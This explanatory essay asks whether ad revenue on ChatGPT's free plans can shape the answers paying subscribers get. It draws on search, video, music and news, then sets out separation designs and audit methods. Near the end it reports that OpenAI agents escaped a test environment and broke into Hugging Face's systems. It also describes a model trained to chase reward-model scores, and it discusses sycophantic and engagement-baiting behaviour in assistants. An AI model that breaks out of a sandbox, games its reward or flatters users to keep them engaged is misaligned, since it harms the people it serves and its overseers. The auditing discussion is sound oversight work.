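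The data covered about a million videos. When creators could show more ads, they became 20 percentage points less likely to copy mainstream content, which halved the original rate of about 40%. The effect came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had the most to gain. Kerkhof argues that viewers who dislike ads can easily find another video on a popular subject, so a creator who wants to show more ads risks losing fewer viewers in a niche. Videos with more ad breaks got more views but relatively fewer likes.

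So ad money changed the shared catalogue, even for subscribers who pay to avoid ads, though the added variety may well be an improvement. Whether ads increase or reduce variety also depends on the kind of ad. Kerkhof cites a 2013 study by Sun and Zhu of a Chinese platform that began sharing ad revenue with bloggers. The ads were easy to ignore, and bloggers copied popular subjects more. ChatGPT's ads are more like these because they appear below the answer and don't interrupt it.

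Advertisers changed the catalogue more directly in 2017. Several large companies found their ads next to extremist videos and pulled them from YouTube, which creators called the "Adpocalypse". YouTube responded with stricter rules about which videos could earn ad revenue, and many creators reported losing more than half of their income. From February 2018, channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers could not earn money from ads. Joseph and Bishop (2024) argue in *Advertising as governance* that the pursuit of audiences for advertisers shapes YouTube's culture and rules.

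In *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023) studied video makers on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, and compared those who also used YouTube with those who didn't. After the stricter rules, the YouTube group published more material for paying fans on Patreon, and that material got more likes. Its titles also became more toxic, according to an automated test. They also describe work by El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, who found that creators who lost their right to ad revenue made fewer and worse videos than those who kept it.

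People who paid for YouTube Premium couldn't watch on YouTube what creators had moved to Patreon, which is similar to the worry about content rules for assistants. Some of that material was offensive, and many subscribers may have been glad it was gone. But advertisers had caused the change, and paying to remove ads didn't reverse it.

It is much less certain that ads also affect YouTube's recommendations. PPC Land's *YouTube's demonetization system silences journalism while fraud thrives* describes a video by the financial analyst Patrick Boyle that gained a million views in two days. YouTube then removed ads from the video, and its view count stopped rising almost immediately. The article cites a study claiming that YouTube also stops recommending videos that lose their ads, which YouTube has denied. One video can't settle this, because whatever led YouTube's software to classify it as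 controversial could also have led the software to stop recommending it.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether YouTube Premium subscribers get different recommendations than non-subscribers. A researcher could create pairs of accounts with identical histories, pay for Premium on one account in each pair, and compare the recommendations. As with ChatGPT's plans, though, matching recommendations wouldn't rule out a bias that affects both accounts.

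YouTube shares ad revenue with the creators who make its videos, so each of them has a personal reason to adapt to what advertisers want. An AI company can avoid giving that incentive to the staff who train its assistant. But YouTube creators can move work that advertisers dislike to Patreon, while an assistant's subscribers have no second version to use if it stops discussing a subject well.

### Music: promotion that Premium doesn't remove

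Spotify Premium removes the ads between songs. Free and paying listeners share recommendation systems and nearly all of the catalogue. There seems to be no published evidence that ads on the free plan have changed the recommendations. But record companies can influence them in another way, including on Premium.

Spotify began testing Discovery Mode in late 2020. An artist or label nominates a song, and Spotify makes it more likely to come up in Radio, Autoplay and certain personalized mixes. There is no upfront fee, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties the song earns there. Both Premium and the free plan include these features, and Spotify's description of the programme does not exclude paying subscribers.

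A label breaks even only if the promotion raises the song's plays in those places by about 43%, since 1.43 times as many plays at 70% of the usual royalty brings in the same money. If every label joined, no song would gain an advantage, and Spotify would still keep the 30%. In 2021, US Representatives Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson warned Spotify about this kind of "race to the bottom".

In November 2025 a listener, Genevieve Capolongo, filed a proposed class action against Spotify in a federal court in New York. She called Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the old practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. Spotify called the claims nonsense. It said Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect the playlists its editors choose, and that it discloses the programme in the app and on its website. Spotify thus disputed how strong and how secret the influence is, but didn't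 deny that a label can affect which song plays next by accepting lower royalties.

This would not count as a leak, because Spotify would have the same reason to run Discovery Mode if it had no ads. It owes royalties on Premium plays too, so it benefits from a discount on those royalties. An AI company with no ads could face a similar temptation if it earned a commission on what people bought through its assistant. An investigator who found that Plus favoured certain mattress brands would need to rule out commissions before concluding that ads on the Free plan were the cause.

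Discovery Mode, like the reward model in Chai's app, is easier to undo than behavior trained into a model's weights. Spotify could turn it off for Premium listeners, as long as its recommendation system hadn't already learned from the extra plays.

### News: one text for readers and advertisers

Newspapers and magazines are the closest comparison to an AI model that free and paying users share. Every reader gets the same articles, and those who buy a copy usually get the ads too. Because readers and advertisers both pay for the articles, it is possible to study which group the text favours when their interests conflict.

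In a 2006 study, the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz examined whether each of five publications was more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had recently advertised in it. Three were personal finance magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, and two were newspapers, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

A successful fund company may both advertise more and deserve more recommendations, so Reuter and Zitzewitz accounted for each fund's features, how often the publication had mentioned the fund before, and how much the company spent on advertising in total. Holding total spending constant let them test whether a company did better in the magazines where it spent more.

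The study found a link between advertising and fund recommendations in all three magazines, but not in the two newspapers. Investors put significantly more money into recommended funds. Those funds didn't go on to earn unusual returns, but neither did the funds that the magazines would probably have chosen without the bias, so readers seem to have lost little. That result depends on how hard it is for anyone to pick a winning fund. It would not carry over to a product whose quality is easier to judge, such as a mattress, because a buyer steered to a bad one would be worse off.

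Graham Beattie and colleagues (2021) studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls, which readers want to know about but carmakers would rather not publicize. They compared each newspaper's coverage with how regularly each manufacturer had advertised in it over the previous two years. Newspapers wrote less about recalls by their regular advertisers. Beattie and colleagues also found some evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that less coverage led to more deaths on the road.

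The bias was weaker where newspapers competed with one another for readers, and stronger where websites competed with them for advertising. This fits the theory that newspapers compromise between two sources of revenue, because competition for readers makes readers more likely to leave, while competition for advertising makes each remaining advertiser harder to replace.

Neither study could assign advertising at random, so hidden differences between newspapers might explain part of the result. For example, a newspaper in a town that depends on a car factory might get more car ads and also have readers who dislike bad news about cars.

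Ad revenue can also free a publisher from other pressures. Kerkhof cites work by Maria Petrova, who found that nineteenth-century American newspapers with more ad revenue were more likely to be independent of political parties. The alternative to money from advertisers was often money from politicians. An AI company that gave up ads would also need other income, and the investors or large business customers who provided it could make demands too.

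### Do shared products follow the ad money?

The four cases suggest that a company can easily remove ads for people who pay, but that ad revenue still influences anything it makes in a single version for everyone. The table shows how far the evidence supports this.

| Case | What paying removes | What stays shared | Did ad money change the shared part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | All ads, on Kagi | Much of Google's index | Pressure on staff and some effect on Chrome; no proof for results |
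| Video | YouTube's own ads | Catalogue and recommendations | Yes for the catalogue, sometimes for the better; unknown for recommendations |
| Music | Ads between songs | Catalogue and recommendations | No evidence; Discovery Mode has another cause |
| News | Usually nothing | The text | Yes in finance magazines and recall coverage; not in two newspapers' fund advice |

The first half of the rule holds up well, but the second half is too strong. Advertising clearly changed the shared product in video and in some news, but in search the public evidence shows only pressure and choices about the browser. The two newspapers with no measurable bias in their fund advice also depended on advertising, so a company can take ad money without changing its product.

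Researchers also tend to study cases where they expect to find an effect. A few large advertisers have a lot at stake in coverage of mutual funds and car recalls, and a study of book reviews or weather reports might have found nothing. The share of published studies that find an effect is therefore a poor guide to how often ads affect shared products.

Subscription revenue also affects what producers make. Kerkhof cites a study by Seamans and Zhu in which higher subscription prices went along with more varied newspapers, much as more ads went along with more varied videos. Higher prices and more ads both give customers a reason to leave, and producers respond by becoming harder to replace. Some of what looks like the influence of advertisers may therefore be producers' response to the risk of losing customers.

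These cases suggest that bias is more likely in choices that users can't easily check. Readers of the finance magazines couldn't easily spot bias in the lists of recommended funds, since many funds could plausibly have been included. An assistant makes a similar choice when it recommends one of several decent mattresses. Hiding a dangerous fault in a sponsor's product would carry a greater risk of scandal, although the recall study shows that this risk didn't fully protect newspaper readers.

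Money problems also seem to matter more than the size of the ad business. Google had been selling search ads for almost two decades when the 2019 emails were written, and the search team came under this pressure because revenue had fallen behind plan. The newspapers' bias was stronger where websites competed for their advertisers. OpenAI will probably fall well short of its 2026 forecast for ad revenue, so its staff may already be having similar arguments.

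## Which parts of the service would have to be separated, and at what cost

Ad revenue can change subscribers' answers only through something the free and paid plans share, such as a model, a prompt, a set of test results or the people who decide what to release. A provider can separate any of these, at a cost that ranges from almost nothing for a second prompt to the price of a second model.

### The ad system, the prompt and the features

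A provider can separate the choice and display of ads by keeping the ads and bids away from the model that writes the answer. OpenAI already does this. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's ad services have their own models and code, including a model that writes a neutral introduction for each ad. An advertiser therefore can't change the answer above its ad. The extra cost is small, because OpenAI would need most of these systems to sell ads anyway.

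Users can still bring commercial text into a conversation themselves. ChatGPT can't see the ads by default, but OpenAI lets people share one with it through the "Ask ChatGPT" menu option, and later chats can refer to that exchange. Someone who clicks on one of the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing has a conversation with a business. None of this affects a subscriber's answers unless OpenAI trains on the transcripts.

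Separate system prompts also cost little, and they can change a model's behavior considerably. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a "Personality System Prompt Update" from January 2026, which made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A provider could make a change like that on one plan only. Separate prompts keep an instruction written for the free plan from reaching Plus, but they don't remove any behavior trained into the weights that both plans share.

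Product features are harder to separate because plans share models. In March 2026 OpenAI gave Free and Go users GPT-5.4 mini for harder questions. Paying users got the same model as a fallback when they reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. If OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.4 mini to increase ad views, Plus subscribers who reached that limit would have used the tuned model too. A provider that wants to protect subscribers needs a version of every model they use, including fallbacks, that hasn't been tuned this way.

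By late October, OpenAI was offering different models on plans with ads and plans without them. According to its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Free and Go users were getting GPT-5.6 Luna, while GPT-6 Sol was rolling out to eligible paid plans without ads. The split may not last, since Moon (2026) had reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* on 8 October that GPT-6 would reach everyone. The split also doesn't show that training was separate, because two models can have different weights and still have learned from the same ratings. But OpenAI can evidently afford to run different models for different plans, so it already pays much of the cost of separating that part of the service.

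Separating models by plan would also leave some ad-free users on the free plan's model. Free users can accept lower limits in exchange for no ads, and OpenAI shows no ads to teenagers with free accounts. Giving Plus a better model would not protect either group.

### Conversation logs and ratings

To separate the logs, a provider would label each conversation with the plan it came from, whether an ad appeared, and whether the user clicked it or went on to talk to a sponsored agent. It could then leave conversations that contain an ad or a sponsor's messages out of training, which would stop the assistant from imitating sales talk and have little downside. Excluding all conversations from Free and Go would hurt subscribers a lot.

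Separating subscribers' ratings from free users' would mostly harm people with unusual needs. Suppose 3,600 people a month rate ChatGPT's answers about disability claims and, at the ratio of 17 free users to one subscriber, 200 of them subscribe. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has raised the share of thumbs-down ratings from 10% to 13%, OpenAI needs about 1,770 ratings of each version. Collecting them takes a month with everyone's ratings but almost eighteen months with subscribers' alone, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the model several times.

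Subscribers gain from this feedback. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If a free user flags a wrong answer about a disability claim, that answer would be just as wrong for a subscriber. A company that ignored most of its users would be slower to find such faults. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes an update to ChatGPT's most-used model as directly reflecting user feedback.

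A provider can keep ads from influencing the shared model and still train it on feedback from free users, as a company without ads probably would. It only has to remove the effect of ads on that feedback. For instance, someone annoyed by an ad might give the answer above it a thumbs-down. The provider could check for this by comparing ratings from free conversations with and without an ad.

It helps to divide the data from ad plans into revenue data (ad views, clicks and purchases), engagement data (return visits, messages sent and time spent) and feedback (ratings, corrections and complaints). Revenue data should not be used to train an assistant that is supposed to be independent of ads, while feedback is mostly appropriate for training. Engagement data is harder to decide on, because a person may come back for good reasons or bad ones, and on an ad plan the provider earns money either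 way.

### The reward signal and post-training

Separating the reward signal means keeping revenue and engagement data from ad plans out of the score used to train the model. This takes hardly any extra computing. It stops the provider from training the model directly towards more ad views, though staff could still pick the most engaging of several models trained without that data.

A provider can go further and post-train a different version for each plan. This used to mean storing and running a complete second set of weights. Add-on weights are cheaper. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

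A network consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers *x* and multiplies it by a matrix *W*. Ordinary post-training adjusts all of *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

output = Wx + BAx

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

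An add-on that small can still store a learned behavior. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found in 2025 that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, even at a rank of 1. They explain that the score for each attempt contains very little information, so the add-on doesn't have much to store. Add-ons could fall behind full training when the model learns from large sets of written examples.

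The add-on's contents matter more than its size. The safe arrangement is to train the shared model without revenue or engagement data from ad plans and to put whatever the ad business wants into an add-on for Free and Go. A provider may be tempted to train the shared model on everything and give Plus an add-on that corrects it, but the correction would work only on the kinds of conversation that Plus training happened to cover.

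### What separate post-training would cost

The computing cost of post-training varies widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. By contrast, xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of the model's initial training. OpenAI doesn't publish its figures.

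The plans can share the training for reasoning and separate only the training that sets tone, length and how an answer ends. Advertisers have no stake in whether a proof or a program is correct, and automatic checks can supply much of the score for reasoning. Repeating a run as large as Grok 4's for each plan would be ruinously expensive, but most of that computing presumably went on reasoning and would not have to be repeated.

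Serving the variants would add little cost. Ying Sheng and colleagues showed in 2023, with a system called S-LoRA, that one graphics processor could serve thousands of add-ons on top of a single shared model. A provider with only two variants can also add *BA* into *W* beforehand, so that answers take no longer, and run each variant on its own machines. ChatGPT needs many copies of its models anyway, but dividing the machines between two variants would make them less flexible. If a service uses 10,000 servers and keeps 100 spare for random surges, two pools of 5,000 would need about 71 spares each, because random surges grow with the square root of traffic. The split would add about 42 servers, or 0.4%.

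Staff time is probably the larger expense. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training and testing. Keeping a separate version for each plan would double much of that work. If the extra work cost $100 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 17 cents a month for each of 50 million subscribers, or 5% of ad revenue at the $2 billion annual rate from before the holiday season.

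OpenAI already does some tuning by product. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ChatGPT's Chat tab in November. OpenAI can also tune a version for a particular plan.

Training a separate base model for paying users is much harder to justify. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the largest models have become far more expensive since. Base models are trained on plenty of commercial writing from the web, including sponsored reviews, but that would also be true at a company with no ads. The provider's own ads could influence the base model through chat logs or text written by an ad-plan model, and the provider can filter those out of the training data without building a second base model.

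### Release metrics and bonuses

Even if staff never see revenue data while training the model, they can still see it when they choose which version to release. To prevent this, reports on A/B tests would have to leave out ad views and the return visits of people on ad plans. Staff could still judge candidate models by feedback from all users and by what subscribers do. For ordinary questions this loses little accuracy, because a test on 1% of 50 million subscribers still includes 500,000 people. For rare needs, staff would have to rely on ratings and expert testers.

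The same rule has to cover changes to settings, which people don't usually think of as releases. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two of its settings because, it said, it had "observed users prefer faster responses". That may well have been the right decision, but it shows that observed preferences can change an assistant without any change to the reward signal. Faster answers also leave room for more conversations in a day.

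Some data from ad plans has to stay available whatever the rule. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had picked up a rise in flagged content. A company should be able to act on such a warning even if it comes from free users. The exception should let staff use this data to decide whether to withdraw a model for safety, but not to argue for releasing one.

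Bonuses are the last of the shared parts. A provider can set no targets for ad revenue or daily use on ad plans for the people who train and release models, which is roughly Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice for jobs that are hard to measure. It can't easily remove their interest in the company's success, because staff who own shares get richer if investors believe ad revenue will reach $100 billion by 2030, even if their bonuses don't depend on ads. Paying them only in cash would remove that incentive but make them much harder to hire.

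### Four designs

A provider could combine these separations in many ways. These four cover the range, and all of them assume separate system prompts.

| Design | What the plans share | What the provider keeps apart | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad wall | All training and release decisions | Ad selection and display | Very little; OpenAI already has one |
| Data bar | All training and release decisions | The same, and staff can't use revenue or engagement data from ad plans for rewards or releases | Record-keeping, slower decisions, forgone ad revenue |
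| Separate tuning | First training and general post-training | The same as the ad wall, plus the last stage of post-training and its reward signal | A second round of tuning and tests for each release |
| Separate models | Research, staff and buildings | The same as the ad wall, plus all training | A second first training |

The data bar is much the cheapest way to go beyond the ad wall. It is also the easiest to get wrong.

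### Why barring data is harder than it sounds

Staff who aren't allowed to see ad revenue can still select for it unintentionally if a measure they are allowed to use is correlated with it. Suppose they choose among ten candidate models by a satisfaction score that, across the candidates, has a correlation of 0.5 with ad revenue. Picking the model with the highest score raises satisfaction by about 1.5 standard deviations and ad revenue by about 0.75 standard deviations.

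Choosing a model by a score that correlates with ad revenue doesn't necessarily let advertising influence the model, because a company with no ads that used the same score would have picked the same one. Advertising does have an influence if the provider chose that score over another because it correlates with revenue. The separation therefore has to cover the choice of measures as well as the data. That choice happens in meetings, where it's difficult to prove why people preferred one score to another. A provider could limit the problem by fixing its measures in advance and recording its reasons for every later change.

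Engagement data can also influence a new model through older models. OpenAI says that it begins post-training with ideal answers written by "humans or existing models". If one of those existing models learned from engagement data, its answers can pass on what it learned, even if the new model's own score uses no such data. Deleting sales phrases from the answers may not be enough, because in experiments traits have passed between models with the same origin through lists of numbers. The provider would need a record of which model wrote each piece of training text and what that model had learned from. For text written before the bar took effect, such a record may not exist.

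Separation is easier for ChatGPT in one respect, because its ads began in February 2026. Models that OpenAI finished before it started planning the ads can't have been influenced by its ad business, even if they flatter people as GPT-4o did. OpenAI could get example answers free of that influence from those older models and human writers, but it would lose quality because its newer models write better answers.

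A product manager who has seen the ad figures can't forget them when writing instructions for raters. If the instructions ask raters to favour "proactive" answers, the ratings will push the model toward answers that increase ad revenue, even if the raters have never seen an ad. Staff who haven't seen the figures could write the instructions instead, though this would be slower. But if the same executives are responsible for both ads and the assistant, some people will always know the figures for both.

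### One habit in four designs

OpenAI had a similar problem in March 2026, when some of ChatGPT's answers ended with teasers, such as a promise to tell the user three more things. On 16 March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving "You'll never believe…" as an example.

The teasers probably came from the system prompt. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a forum post from that month, describes 450 runs in which GPT-5 models answered a question about raking a yard, one that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. With no system prompt, none of the runs produced a teaser. Nor did any of the 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to a broader set of questions. The teasers also seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and later disappear from all of them together, as would be expected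 if the prompt had changed. Training might still have made the models easy to prompt into writing teasers, a possibility the post acknowledges.

The tendency to make plain offers of more help, by contrast, is in the weights, since GPT-5.3-chat offered to do extra work in 19% of its answers without any prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 71%. Nothing connects either habit to advertising. The ad test was well under way when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant and said that the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", so if ad revenue was encouraging this habit, something else outweighed it.

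Suppose a model ends 20% of its answers with a follow-up question, and staff at the provider propose training it to do so 60% of the time. After the mattress answer, it might ask, "Would you like to compare three models under $800?" In a test on the free plan, people send 8% more messages and see 5% more ads. Subscribers rate the new answers about the same as the old ones.

An ad wall alone does not stop the change. The answering model, which has never seen an ad, adds the question, and the ad system then has more answers to put ads under. The provider could truthfully tell the public that no ad had influenced any answer. Plus subscribers get the question too, without an ad beneath it, and have to read an extra line every time. A promise not to optimize for time spent might give someone grounds to object, but the staff could reply that they were measuring messages, not time.

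A data bar should stop the question at two stages, training and release. The reward signal can't count replies from ad plans, so training has no reason to favour the question. If someone trains a candidate by hand to ask it, the release report leaves out the extra messages and ads. The report then shows only a change that subscribers neither like nor dislike, which leaves no good reason to adopt it. The question could still get through if the raters' instructions call for proactive answers, or if a model that constantly asks such questions wrote the example answers. And if both free users and subscribers had clearly preferred the question, the provider could adopt it without breaking the rule, as a company with no ads might.

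With separate tuning, the provider trains the question into the add-on for the free plan and leaves the Plus version at 20%. With no subscribers using the free version, the provider might well go from 60% to 80% there. Subscribers are safe as long as they never fall back on the free plan's version and the provider hasn't already trained the habit into the shared part. But separate tuning only allows the two versions to behave differently and doesn't ensure that the provider will keep them different. If the change does well enough on Free, a manager could order it for Plus too, so that ChatGPT feels the same everywhere.

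Separate models would stop the question at the same place, and the manager could overrule them in the same way. The extra money buys protection against accidents. The free plan's training can't end up in a shared stage by mistake, because there isn't one, and text from the free plan's model is less likely to pass on hidden traits to a model with a different origin. That text could still teach the Plus model to ask follow-up questions if it contains many of them.

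### The least that would keep the promise

OpenAI backs up its promise of answer independence by saying that ads run on separate systems and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter the responses. This describes the separation between advertisers and answers well, but it doesn't cover what OpenAI itself might do to earn more from advertisers.

The ad wall and separate prompts are almost enough to protect subscribers from favouritism towards particular companies, since a provider has little reason to train such favouritism into the weights. It could still enter through the training data, so the provider should also exclude chats that contain an ad or a sponsor's agent. This requires little extra work, and subscribers would lose almost nothing by it.

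Advertiser bias also includes avoiding what advertisers dislike. The ad wall is too weak to prevent this because it doesn't hide from staff that chats about health or politics earn no ad revenue. Hiding that requires a bar on sharing data that also covers which conversations are eligible for ads.

Preventing engagement bias requires at least the data bar. An ad wall has no effect on it, as the follow-up question shows. Separate tuning would prevent some accidents that a data bar might miss, but without a rule about release decisions, subscribers would still depend on the provider's restraint. It also wouldn't protect free users who have turned ads off, because they would still get the more engaging version. A data bar would protect them because it applies to the model that everyone uses.

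A bar on using advertising data is the least separation that would keep the whole promise, provided it also covers the choice of measures, the instructions for raters, the models that write training text and managers' targets. Adding separate tuning would be sensible if the ad business grew so large that staff kept finding ways round the rule. Separate models are hard to defend at any likely price, because most of the money would go on repeating the initial training, which ads influence very little.

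If a provider quietly stopped following the data bar, the rule about what staff may look at, subscribers could not tell from the product. Separate weights are easier to check because they are files that somebody could copy and compare.

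## How outsiders could check and enforce the separation

Asking ChatGPT the same questions on a Free account and a Plus account can't detect a leak through shared weights, because the leak would affect both plans. Suppose a mattress brand appears in 12% of the answers on both plans, but would have appeared in only 10% if OpenAI had no ad business. The comparison would show no difference between the plans, even though subscribers were getting a bias of two percentage points.

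The 10% baseline is for a model that outsiders can't query and that OpenAI may never have trained. An auditor has to estimate the baseline from other evidence or persuade OpenAI to train the model.

### Matched questions on free and paid plans

Comparing the answers from two plans can still catch a sponsor's instruction in one plan's prompt, or an add-on trained for one plan. The comparison works best when both plans offer the same model. If Free runs a smaller model than Plus, a mattress brand may appear more often on one plan only because the larger model contains more information about mattresses.

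The Free plan also allows a cleaner comparison, because its users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. If the same model recommends different mattresses to accounts with and without ads, the ad system is probably affecting the answers.

Two identical accounts can get different answers by chance, or because the provider has put them in different A/B tests. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok's ads, used two accounts with the same name, age and behaviour for every setting it tested. An auditor of ChatGPT could do the same, and count only differences between plans that are larger than those between identical accounts. Maier and colleagues fixed their number of trials in advance, which stops researchers from collecting answers until a difference turns up. They also stored every reply, so other people can grade the same replies again.

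The auditor should test the ChatGPT app itself. OpenAI also sells programmers direct access to its models, but answers obtained that way come without ChatGPT's system prompt, so they can't reveal an instruction in that prompt.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in brand mentions from 10% to 12%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly

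n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The term in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. With *p₁* at 0.10 and *p₂* at 0.12, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 answers per group.

Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 14,700 answers per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition, which would let an auditor reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 25%. That was enough for their experiment, in which many rates differed by tens of points, but a company that wanted to favour advertisers discreetly would keep the rise much smaller.

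The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 3,800 times would reveal little about shopping advice in general, so the auditor needs hundreds of different questions.

### Before and after an advertiser arrives

An auditor can estimate the missing baseline by asking the assistant the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, then comparing the change for that company's brands with the change for similar brands that never advertised. An ad-free rival such as Claude provides a second comparison. The figures in this invented example are changes in how often each assistant mentions the brands.

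| Assistant | Brands that began advertising in ChatGPT | Similar brands that didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +4 points | +1 point | 3 points |
| Ad-free rival | +3 points | +1 point | 2 points |

Including the comparison brands accounts for the possibility that a new ChatGPT model mentions more brands of every kind. Comparing ChatGPT with the rival accounts for the possibility that advertisers became better known everywhere, perhaps because they also bought television ads. Subtracting both effects leaves a rise of one point that might be due to ChatGPT's ads.

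Companies that buy ads in ChatGPT may also rewrite their web pages so that ChatGPT cites them more often. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which such changes made a source up to about 40% more visible in AI answers. If this works better on ChatGPT than on Claude, it will look like a leak even if the ads have not affected the model. Turning off web search would remove most of the effect of recent rewriting.

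The timing of a bias also helps outsiders tell where it comes from. If ads influence answers while ChatGPT is writing them, the bias should start and stop with the ad campaign. If the bias is in the model's weights, it should appear when OpenAI releases a new model and persist after the campaign ends.

A group of advertisers could make the test much stronger, without OpenAI's help, by tossing a coin for each brand to decide whether to advertise it. The advertised and unadvertised brands would otherwise differ only by chance. But the test would need many brands. If mentions of a typical brand shift up or down by about 5 points between model versions for unrelated reasons, detecting an average effect of 2 points would take about 98 advertised brands and 98 others. Collecting more answers about each brand wouldn't reduce that number.

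Outsiders can't isolate the effect of ads on the model by comparing countries, even though OpenAI introduced ads in them at different times. A subscriber in a country without ads may use the same weights as everyone else, which is also why comparing plans fails.

Auditors should also record which alternatives the model stops mentioning. A model can favour an advertiser without praising it, by leaving out a cheaper competitor that it used to mention. Common measures of answer quality detect false statements but tend to miss such omissions.

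### Measuring engagement

Comparison brands can't help detect engagement bias, because a more flattering model flatters every user. Investigators can only compare the model with those of ad-free rivals. There are few such rivals, and each releases new models every few months and has its own reasons to keep users coming back. If an investigator found that ChatGPT had become more flattering than Claude since February 2026, that would be a single before-and-after comparison with many possible explanations.

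The behaviour itself is also harder to define. A follow-up question after the mattress answer can save one user time and waste another's. A single count won't separate the two cases, but several measures together might:

- how often the assistant ends a complete answer with a question or an offer
- how often it gives up a correct claim when the user objects
- how many messages a user needs to finish a fixed task
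- how it responds when the user says goodbye

The last measure has worked on other products. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied AI companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies to users who were leaving used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something.

To count messages, an auditor would need a simulated user that stops as soon as the task is done. If tasks take four messages on average, with a standard deviation of three, the auditor would need about 3,500 conversations with each version to detect an increase of 0.2 messages. The extra messages might improve the result, so human judges would have to check whether they did.

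Some effects take months to appear. A model could gradually change what people want, or how much they rely on it, while each answer looked reasonable. To study that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and account for other influences on them. They would also need old answers for comparison. It would cost little to ask every assistant the same questions each week and publish the replies, and somebody should be doing so.

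### The comparison inside the company

OpenAI could measure a leak directly by running the paired-training experiment on real user data. It would only have to run the last stage of post-training twice, once with the signals from ad plans and once without. An outside auditor should choose the questions used to compare the two models, because the company might choose ones on which it expects no difference. The auditor could also record a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and later check it against the model on OpenAI's servers.

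If the two versions behave alike, the signals left out of one had little effect. But rater instructions written with the ad figures in mind would affect both versions, so an auditor has to read the company's records to find that influence.

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reward definitions and rater instructions | Whether any score uses clicks, ad views or return visits from ad plans, and why staff chose each measure |
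| Launch criteria and test reports | Which figures staff saw before each release, and whose objections they overruled |
| Data lineage | Which plan, or which older model, each piece of training text came from, and whether an ad or a sponsored agent appeared in it |
| Bonus and promotion targets | Whether people who train or release models gain from ad revenue or from daily use on ad plans |

Auditors will need more than records. Some of the clearest warnings about the flattering GPT-4o update were in a Slack channel. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of the leading AI companies also interview staff and examine the training process. It also recommends including addiction to AI among the risks to audit and verifying what companies claim. Both would bring engagement bias within an audit's scope.

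Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and think the top two aren't yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, an audit could confirm that the records are consistent with OpenAI's promise, but a determined company might still hide something.

Access to a model's weights and training data makes it much easier for outsiders to find out what the model has learned to seek. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever its reward models would score highly, even where the scores were known to be wrong, and asked four teams to find out what was odd about it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Auditors would face much the same problem with a model that had learned to seek return visits.

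Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when access to a model matters most. Estimates of how differently a model treated two groups, a task rather like counting brand mentions, improved most with more questions and more computing. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive for detecting when a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different question. Both results come from very small models, but they suggest that outsiders can more easily measure the answers they receive than tell whether a company is giving auditors special answers.

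Companies have so far granted much less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

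### What the White House auditors will cover

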